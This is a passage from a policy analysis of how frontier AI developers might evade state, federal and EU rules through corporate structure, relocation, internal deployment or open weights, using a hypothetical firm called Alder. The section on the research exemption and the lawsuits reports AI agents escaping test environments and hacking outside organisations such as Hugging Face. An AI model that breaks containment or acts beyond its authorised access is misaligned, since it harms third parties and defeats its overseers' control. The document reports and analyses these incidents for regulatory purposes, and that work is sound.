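The government can also influence developers through threats, without issuing an order. Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer refused to work with the government before release, according to S&P Global. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that supposedly voluntary reviews have become compulsory in practice, although the president's order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government's power to restrict models may now give developers more reason to want to leave the United States, but it is also the power most likely to stop them.

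Gradual moves are a bigger problem for the argument. Redwood asks whether a company could become fully independent of the US government, which the banks never tried to do. They kept their American parents, staff and investors and moved only what a particular rule covered. Alder could likewise build its next data centre abroad, train its next model there and keep its headquarters in California. The weights would not be exported from the United States because they would be created abroad, although any controlled code or technical information that Alder's researchers sent to the site would be. Newspapers would not report a departure on their front pages, because Alder would still be based in California.

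Redwood discusses this only briefly. It predicts a substantial backlash even if developers move slowly, and cites a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. But the Trump administration rescinded that rule, so it is poor evidence of what the government would do now. Redwood argues more convincingly that the current administration can be lenient about selling chips abroad because American chipmakers profit and officials can cut off later sales, whereas a developer that has left is hard to bring back. That reasoning may not apply to a developer that moves only its training, because most of its profits could stay in the United States.

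Most of the argument also does not apply to companies founded abroad. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek has no American headquarters to move and no weights to take out of California. The US government can still restrict its supply of chips, but that is a different kind of leverage from the one Redwood describes. American researchers could also resign and found a company overseas. Redwood doubts that they could remember enough to compete. That is plausible if they are trying to catch up within a year, but less so over a longer period.

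The argument also applies only to federal rules. If Alder moved from California to Texas to avoid a state AI law, it would export nothing, and a president who disliked the law might welcome the move. Similarly, a developer that trained its models in the United States to avoid the EU's AI Act would bring compute and jobs to a country whose government has criticised EU regulation of American technology companies. Redwood may be right that developers can no longer use the threat of relocation against the federal government, but they can still use it against California and the EU.

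## Whether a law covers one company or the whole group

Whether a move from California to Texas would free Alder from a state AI law depends partly on which of the group's companies the law covers. US swaps rules were weak here because the CFTC's definition of a US person generally left out a bank's foreign subsidiaries. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier developers that take some account of corporate groups.

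### The definitions in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including operations used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the civil penalties in the AI provisions. Smaller frontier developers must still tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a model.

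New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

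Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that replacing the spending test with a revenue test narrowed the class of large developers. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on compute and sold nothing would have met the old test. It now counts as large only if its affiliates bring in enough revenue.

The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's main definitions almost word for word, but it differs elsewhere:

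| | California, as enacted in 2025 | New York, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates | The same |
| Who owes the duties | The developer | The developer |
| Meaning of "person" | Not defined in the AI chapter | Includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" |
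| Link to the state | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither definition of a developer depends on a company's legal seat, so moving Alder Inc.'s legal seat to Texas would not by itself take it outside SB 53. If the work moved to Texas as well, courts would have to decide how far a California law can reach.

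The definitions don't mention who owns the weights either, so a developer that assigned them to a subsidiary after training would still be covered.

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

A group that restructures to avoid a state law has to guess how long the law will last (T in the inequality for when moving is worthwhile). President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Federal action would displace SB 53 only to the extent that a valid federal rule preempts it.

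Such a rule could come from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the bill as targeting state laws aimed at "the development of AI models". The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft met opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

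Neither state's law had been displaced by early December 2026. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, although the new Congress could pass a federal standard. If the draft's wording survived, it would threaten both state laws, because each applies to whoever trained the model. A state law about selling AI might escape the ban.

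### Who trained Alder's model?

Suppose Alder Training runs a training job of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on machines it rents abroad. It has trained a frontier model, so it fits the definition in both states. Alder Inc. may fit it as well. If its researchers in California design the run and give the order to start, Alder Inc. has arguably "initiated the training", even though it hired a subsidiary to do the computing.

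But the definition also requires the same person to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Alder Inc. could argue that only Alder Training used any computing power, because Alder Training rented the machines. I expect a court would be sceptical if people in California were typing the commands.

Alder Inc.'s argument is stronger the less it does. If it only appoints the subsidiary's directors and approves the subsidiary's budget, it looks like a parent exercising the ordinary oversight that the Supreme Court accepted in *Bestfoods*. Neither law defines "initiated", so it is unclear when approving a training run counts as starting one.

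A group might also split a model's training between companies. Say Alder Training uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the first phase, and a sister company uses another 0.8 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations and is a frontier model, but neither company passed the threshold alone. Both states add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

California could argue that the count for a modified model includes the original training run, which would put the sister company over the threshold. New York has a stronger argument, because its definition of a person includes a group acting in concert. Splitting the training among companies also gets harder as models grow, since a model that took 10²⁷ operations would need at least ten companies.

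### Counting affiliates without binding them

If Alder Training earns $30 million a year in fees from its sister companies and Alder Ireland earns $2 billion from customers, Alder Training is a large frontier developer because the two share a parent. A group therefore can't make its developer look small by collecting the revenue through another company in the group.

But Alder Ireland's revenue only affects how the law classifies Alder Training. The duties and penalties still fall on the developer. Alder Ireland does not have to publish a safety plan, and neither does Alder Inc. if it did not initiate the training. California might then have to collect a $1 million penalty from a foreign subsidiary with few assets.

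Other duties apply only to the developer too. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading speech by Alder Inc.'s chief executive might not violate the law if only Alder Training is the developer. The law also bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report serious dangers. Staff on Alder Inc.'s payroll might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

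Alder Labs, which uses the models for the group's own research, is a harder case. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a "third party", but neither states whether a sister company is one. If it is, Alder Training has deployed the model and must publish a report. If it isn't, Alder Labs' work looks like internal use, and Alder Training must assess the risks. Alder Training seems to have some duty either way, but neither law requires Alder Labs to tell Alder Training how it is using the model.

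New York's filing rules go a little further. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the developer. A penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who operates without a current filing, which might include Alder Ireland if it sold access in New York. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, which would hardly deter a company with $2 billion in revenue.

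The state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules. It could use that power to settle what "initiated" means.

Plaintiffs who rely on more general laws often name several companies and leave the court to decide which are liable. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over an attack by about 700 AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance law, and that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information. If so, an outsider would struggle to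 tell which company did what.

Days earlier, four nonprofits had filed a similar case against five AI groups. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names two OpenAI companies and two SpaceX companies, but only Google LLC, not its parent, Alphabet. Naming a company does not make it liable, and the courts have not yet decided either case.

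### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether a law applies to it. Their sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could count spending on compute instead.

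They object to compute thresholds partly because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Newer models also improve when they use more computing power to answer, which a training threshold does not count.

Training compute is also hard to measure. If a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the repeated work may or may not count. The same is true of the compute one model uses to generate training data for another. States could set different rules for these cases, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever rule kept a model under the threshold.

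Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone, for example if a capable agent had access to a weaker model that could provide unpublished details about biological weapons.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also skeptical of regulating uses. They point to a Texas bill that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. A model that deceives its users may also have learned to do so in training, which users cannot control.

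They compare AI to finance, where products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different, they argue, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A spending trigger would also spare small companies and need fewer updates, since the list of leading developers changes more slowly than their models.

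SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly match this proposal. Both use a model's training compute to decide who is a developer, but many of the duties concern the whole organisation, including its security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Affiliates, joint ventures and spin-offs

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that regulators should sometimes target closely related groups of entities, but their sample trigger covers one "individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates. Alder could therefore split $1.8 billion of research spending equally between two subsidiaries, and neither would reach the $1 billion threshold.

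They anticipate this objection. Courts and regulators already have ways to look past corporate structure, they reply, and they list four:

- Veil piercing in corporate law.
- Substantive consolidation, which pools the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy.
- The integrated enterprise test, which treats nominally separate companies as one employer.
- Common control tests in banking regulation.

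They add that so few companies work at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be easy to spot.

The swaps case makes this less reassuring. The banks' de-guaranteeing was also easy to spot, since they wrote to their clients about it, and the CFTC had little trouble understanding it, but the agency's rules allowed it. Veil piercing would be a poor remedy for an open, lawful structure, because courts reserve it for abuse.

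A better fix is to count affiliates when deciding whether the law applies, as California did for revenue. This matters more for a spending test than for a compute test, because a group sets the prices its companies charge one another. If an affiliate rented Alder Training $1.1 billion worth of computing for $300 million, Alder Training's recorded spending would drop by $800 million, but the number of operations would stay the same.

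Joint ventures are harder to cover even with that fix. If Alder and a rival each spend $700 million on their own research, and a venture they own equally spends another $700 million, the three together spend $2.1 billion. But if neither partner controls the venture, it may not be an affiliate of either. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer in their conclusion to "related entities acting in concert", which suggests they would want to count all three together. New York's definition of a person uses similar language.

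In a spin-off, a parent gives up a subsidiary, for example by distributing its shares to the parent's shareholders. If Alder spun off Alder Labs and the new company planned to spend $1.2 billion on research this year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it immediately. Under SB 53, the new company could train a frontier model and still not count as a large frontier developer, because it had no revenue last year and no longer had any affiliates. If Alder Inc. kept directing the new company's work, a regulator could argue that the separation was only formal.

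### Legal entity, control and work

Under a legal-entity test, whether a law applies depends only on which company is named on the contract or the ownership record. Under a control test, it depends on who owns or directs that company. The CFTC's abandoned 2016 proposal applied a control test by covering consolidated subsidiaries. Under a work test, it depends on where people do the decisive work. The 2013 staff advisory applied a work test to swaps arranged by people in the United States. The phrase "initiated the training" adds a small element of the work test to the state laws.

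The tests give different answers for Alder. Assume a US law that covers training by American companies, and apply each test to decide whether the training is American:

| What Alder does | Legal-entity test | Control test | Work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the project in Alder Training's name, while researchers in California run it | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has Alder Training hire its own researchers abroad and run everything there | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
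| Sells Alder Training to unrelated foreign investors, while researchers in California run the project under contract | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A law that applied if either the control test or the work test was met would cover all three rows. To escape it, Alder would have to both give up control of the subsidiary and move the researchers, which is close to really leaving the business.

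### What the wider tests cost

Whether one company controls another is often a matter of opinion. Neither state law sets a percentage of shares that amounts to control, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes affiliates under California's law as "potentially including major investors". A technology company with $50 billion in revenue might own 30 percent of a start-up with $20 million in revenue and appoint some of its directors. The start-up would be a large developer rather than a small one only if that amounted to control.

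The definition can also link companies in unrelated businesses. If one investor controls both an AI developer and a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales, the chain's revenue makes the developer count as large. This is odd but fairly harmless while the duties fall only on the developer, but if lawmakers extended them to every affiliate, the supermarket chain would also need a plan for managing catastrophic AI risk.

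A passive investor with no control is not an affiliate under either law. But investors who aren't sure whether they count as affiliates may give up board seats or invest less, and some of them would have been useful supervisors. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by extending duties only to affiliates that train, hold or run the model. New York's ownership filing is milder still, since it identifies the owners to the state without making them responsible for the model.

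A test based on where the work is done does not cover investors, but it is harder to apply. Engineers in several countries may write the code, choose the data and monitor the training run, and none of these tasks is obviously decisive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe developers trying to automate much of their research. If developers succeed, where people work will mean even less.

California's legislature requires its Department of Technology to consider problems like these when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Developers can determine last year's revenue before training begins, but the location of the decisive work is hard to determine that early and hard for outsiders to verify. The department must review the definitions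 of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it is not required to review "affiliate".

Wider tests also increase the chance of conflict with foreign law. Alder Training has to obey the law of the country where it operates, which might forbid it to disclose something New York requires it to report. Swaps regulators eased this kind of conflict through substituted compliance. Both state laws contain a version of it for incident reports, but only for federal standards that the state has designated. Both also let developers black out parts of their published documents to comply with "any federal or state law", but neither clause mentions foreign law.

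## Whether customers tie a developer to a country's law

A legislature can avoid much of the argument about which company trained a model by regulating whoever sells it in the country. If Alder moves a training project to another subsidiary or continent, the hospitals that pay to use the finished model are still in France and Germany. Beylin likewise found that swaps dealers moved while their customers stayed where they were.

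AI customers have even less reason to move than swaps customers did. A swap is only a promise to pay, and a US manufacturer could have signed one through a treasury subsidiary in another country. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records, however, needs it where the patients are. The seller must therefore follow the local rules or give up the local revenue.

### How the AI Act follows the buyer

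The EU's AI Act relies on this tie to customers for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Its Article 2 covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That company is the model's provider and must meet the Act's obligations for providers.

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. Examples in the European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) include selling access over the internet, building the model into a phone app and copying it onto a customer's own machines. It doesn't matter where the model was trained. A company that sells a model under its own name is the provider even if it had another company develop the model, so Alder can't avoid the Act by leaving the training to a subsidiary.

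Once a model is on sale in Europe, some duties cover its whole life, which the Commission treats as beginning with the first large training run. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious threats to public safety, throughout that life. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training starts.

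A foreign provider could be hard to reach, so Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A representative with reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. But Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines.

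A separate rule covers AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models. It applies to a system run abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. This rule is the main obstacle to the scheme Yew and colleagues imagined, in which a company runs its AI outside the EU and has a person in Europe act on the results. The rule does not mention models on their own.

Alder might also sell its model only to an American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. The Commission would still regard Alder as the model's provider, unless Alder had excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If Alder had done so, the app maker would become the provider and would have to document how Alder trained the model, which it could hardly do without Alder's help. A developer that excludes the EU therefore avoids the Act, but it probably loses most of its indirect European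 sales as well as its direct ones.

All of this depends partly on non-binding guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. US banks faced similar uncertainty under the CFTC's 2013 guidance.

### What it would cost to give up Europe

The inequality for when moving pays also applies to a developer considering leaving the European market. Here C is the yearly cost of complying with EU rules, and V is the yearly profit from European customers. If closing the European business costs nothing (M = 0), leaving pays only when C is greater than V.

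The calculation for Alder needs four assumptions:

- Alder earns €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion from customers in the EU.
- It keeps 40 percent of its European revenue after paying for the computing and staff that serve those customers, which leaves €800 million.
- It would spend just as much on developing models if it left.
- Complying with the AI Act adds 17 percent to its development costs.

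The first three are invented. The last is the higher of the estimates Yew and colleagues cite, and it is not specific to frontier models.

| Alder's yearly development spending | Cost of complying | European profit after complying |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €170 million | €630 million |
| €3 billion | €510 million | €290 million |
| €4.7 billion | €800 million | About zero |
| €6 billion | €1.02 billion | A loss of €220 million |

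Alder would gain financially by leaving only if compliance cost it more than €800 million a year, or 40 percent of its European revenue. It would have to put 2,000 systems through the process each year to reach that cost at €400,000 per system, the other estimate that Yew and colleagues cite.

The answer depends on the profit margin. If Alder kept only 10 percent of its European revenue after computing costs, its profit there would be €200 million, and leaving would be more profitable than staying once development spending passed about €1.2 billion. A developer that is growing fast but earning little from each customer is therefore more likely to leave than one would expect from its sales, unless it expects those customers to become profitable later.

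The 17 percent figure probably overstates what Alder would save, because Alder would have to do some of the same work under California's law even if it sold nothing in Europe. But the table leaves out the cost of delay, which could be large if Alder had to hold back a new model while a rival released one.

Fines hardly affect whether a developer leaves Europe. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder the maximum is €300 million. If it paid that every year, it would still make €500 million a year in Europe. At a 40 percent margin, maximum fines every year would drive out only a developer that earned less than 7.5 percent of its revenue in Europe, because its profit there would be less than 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

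By the same arithmetic, a fine may be too small to make Alder comply. If complying costs €170 million a year, breaking the rules is cheaper as long as the yearly chance of a maximum fine stays below about 57 percent. But since August 2026 the AI Office has also had a stronger sanction, the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Using this power would put the whole €800 million at risk, and Alder can avoid that risk only by complying or by giving up the money voluntarily.

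Corporate structure could still affect the size of the fine. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover without specifying whether that includes the rest of its group. If Alder Ireland were the provider and only its own €2 billion counted, the maximum would drop from €300 million to €60 million. If the provider were a subsidiary with €30 million in fees from sister companies, the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission would presumably argue that the whole group's turnover counts.

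### Products held back from Europe

A developer can withhold one product from a market without leaving it entirely, and then it loses only the profit from that product. Large technology companies have done this several times. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was, it said, unpredictable. It continued to release text-only models there. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones the same year and released them in April 2025.

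Apple objected to an EU competition law for large digital platforms, and Meta's dispute was largely about whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts, so neither case was mainly about the AI Act. Both companies kept selling their other products in Europe, as the exit calculation would predict.

Meta later refused to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. A provider that does not sign can show in other ways that it complies, so Meta's refusal was not a withdrawal.

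A company that withholds a product gives up the business that the rule covers, as Meta and Apple did in Europe. This is exit rather than regulatory arbitrage, in which a company keeps the business but escapes the rule. Europeans went without the products, but they also avoided any harm from using them that the rules were meant to prevent. Lancieri and colleagues describe the underlying choice as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, and a product sold in Texas but not in France is a small example of fragmentation.

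Exit can become arbitrage if the product still reaches Europeans by another route. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 multimodal models, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but it allowed Europeans to use other companies' products built on those models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a licence might not count as a clear exclusion, since the models could still enter the EU in another company's app.

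Exit also protects Europeans from some AI risks more than others. If Alder stops selling a model in Europe, the model can't give a patient in Lyon bad medical advice through Alder's service, but someone in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### Models that have no customers

Customers do the least to tie a developer to a country's law when it trains models or deploys them internally, because neither activity needs a buyer. In this way, both resemble trading between dealers, which banks moved offshore most easily.

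Internal deployment can also be riskier than sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give their own staff versions of a model that comply with any request. A model used internally may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

They compared the AI Act and its Code of Practice with the California and New York laws and with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps.

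The federal bill defines deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody. Developers would have to hand over information on request, but the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model kept inside the company. California and New York cover internal use by requiring a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively".

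In the EU, the AI Act covers a general-purpose model only if the provider places it on the market, but it also covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use. According to the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has placed the model on the market. A company that uses a model internally normally connects it to tools and data, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational internal use.

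That conclusion is less useful against a group like Alder, because the EU AI Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use "in the Union". If Alder Labs uses a model only in California, where it works, and Alder never sells that model in Europe, the Act doesn't seem to apply on this basis.

The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is "essential" to something the company supplies to others or that affects people's rights in the EU. Suppose Alder Labs uses an unreleased model to write most of the training code for the model that Alder Ireland sells. The Commission could argue that the unreleased model is essential to the product. Alder could reply that every company uses tools to make its products and that a tool is not on the market just because the product is. The guidelines don't explain what "essential"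 means.

A regulator can ask for an assessment of each version of a product on sale. Developers can change an internal model every day, so an assessment of it can soon be out of date. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. California and New York require summaries of internal risks every quarter. The EU's Code instead requires a new review when capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what is material.

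Regulators may not know that an internal model exists, because it has no customers to complain about it and outside researchers and journalists can't test it. The EU's Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the provider places it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents. The federal bill would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's registration rule identifies developers but not their internal models.

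Any migration is hard to detect because information is missing. Beylin could compare figures from two agencies, but an outsider might have no figures to show it if Alder did more of its internal work abroad.

One remedy that Kwon and Casper consider is to bar a developer from selling its models until it shows that it is following the rules on internal use. This would give a government some influence over work that has no customers, but how much would depend on what the sales are worth to the developer. If internal rules slowed Alder's research at a cost of €900 million a year, Alder would lose less by giving up €800 million in European profit. The bar on sales would also have no effect on a company that sold no models.

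### The research exemption

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions that developers might use for internal work. One covers purely scientific research. The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers amended other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but left both exemptions unchanged.

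Kwon and Casper read both exclusions narrowly. They think the first covers systems built for science itself, such as models that researchers make to study safety problems, but not work to speed up a company's next commercial model. They think the second ends once a company starts relying on a system, even if the company never sells it. Yew and colleagues were less sure that the Act excludes commercial research. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the coverage of internal deployment "an open question".

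Two accidents in the summer of 2026, neither of which involved a customer, made the question urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties on systemic risk apply from the start of the large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts disagree on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released, because the Act regulates products and depends on concepts such as placing on the market.

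The Commission's guidelines give it some support, because they treat a model as the same model throughout its development. If OpenAI or Anthropic later sold the model that escaped, the Commission could argue that the duty to manage its risks already existed during the test. It could also argue that the test became one in real-world conditions when it reached real companies' computers. The companies could answer that they meant the tests to be contained, and that the Act exempts testing before release. A court would have to follow the Act's text if it conflicted with the guidelines.

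The AI Office first asked the companies to provide documents voluntarily. It judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had revealed the requests on 14 October. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. These requests let the Commission fill some of the information gap, at least for companies that already sell models in Europe and for incidents it has heard about.

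On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither, and its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. They also said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU, which suggests it may be considering effects in the EU as well as customers there.

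Even if the Commission wins that argument, it may struggle to enforce its reading of the Act. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider ordered to restrict a model could say it had shut that model down and was using another. If the Commission loses, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, even when the developer has millions of European customers.

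### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights instead of selling access to it. These developers don't need an office, sales staff or paying customers in the user's country.

The AI Act still formally applies, because the Commission counts uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU as placing it on the market if the developer does so in the course of business. Developers that release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some duties, such as appointing a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

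The threat of losing customers means little to a developer that earns nothing from its European users. V in the exit calculation is close to zero for such a developer, so even a small compliance cost could make it worthwhile to exclude Europe in the licence. A European company that built the model into a product would then become the provider and have to meet the provider's duties itself. This would discourage businesses from using the model, because they would have trouble documenting training they had not done. It would deter private users much less, since the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

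A recall is also much weaker once the weights are public. If Alder sells access over the internet, it can cut off every European user by changing settings on its own machines. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own copy and ask hosting websites to do the same, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep using it and pass it on.

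## Whether compute and chips tie a developer to a country's law

Even a developer with no customers needs tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and the data centers that house them are slow to build and hard to hide.

This lets governments regulate a developer through the location of its compute or through its supply of chips, a controlled input like the quarry's explosives. If Alder Training runs a data centre in Norway, Norwegian inspectors can enter it and a Norwegian court can close it, wherever Alder has its seat. The United States is one of the few countries that control the making of advanced chips, so it can refuse to supply Alder's data centre even though the building is in Norway.

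### Where the compute is

The United States also hosts most of the world's AI compute. As of May 2025, it had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch has since used customs records to estimate where chips go, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. 何 (2026) reported in October, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that by this method the United States took 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, partly because it relies more on slower chips.

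American companies own an even larger share of compute than these figures suggest. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are abroad, but a US law can still bind the companies.

Construction is slowly spreading outside the US. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. It warns that the US lead is fragile because power grids, permits and local opposition increasingly hold projects back, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. For example, OpenAI announced plans in May 2025 for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi.

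Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that China will have about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031, Europe 5 percent, and other countries outside the United States 11 percent. That leaves about 69 percent for the United States. The very large projects planned in those other countries total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the forecast for all of Europe, but they are more likely to fall through.

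A developer that wants to train abroad therefore has far fewer buildings to choose from than at home, which raises M, the one-off cost of moving. It may also face new dangers there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become increasingly interested in data centres as a way to harm their rivals.

### The rule that would have kept compute at home

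In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Redwood cited this rule as requiring US companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States.

Suppose Alder had 400,000 chips of equal power. It could have put no more than 200,000 abroad, and after that every chip it added in Norway would have needed a matching one at home. This would have limited gradual moves abroad. But the limit applied to chips, not training runs, so Alder could have trained its most powerful model on its foreign chips and used its American chips to serve customers.

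Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights. Nothing has replaced the requirement to keep compute at home.

### How US rules follow a chip abroad

US export law can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. Under what lawyers call the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under US law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as TSMC does in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that for advanced chips this rule still applies worldwide. The law can then require a licence at each later step in the chip's life:

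1. A server maker in Taiwan ships the chip to a data centre in Japan.
2. The data centre sells the chip to another Japanese company.
3. The new owner keeps the chip where it is but starts renting its computing power to a Chinese customer.

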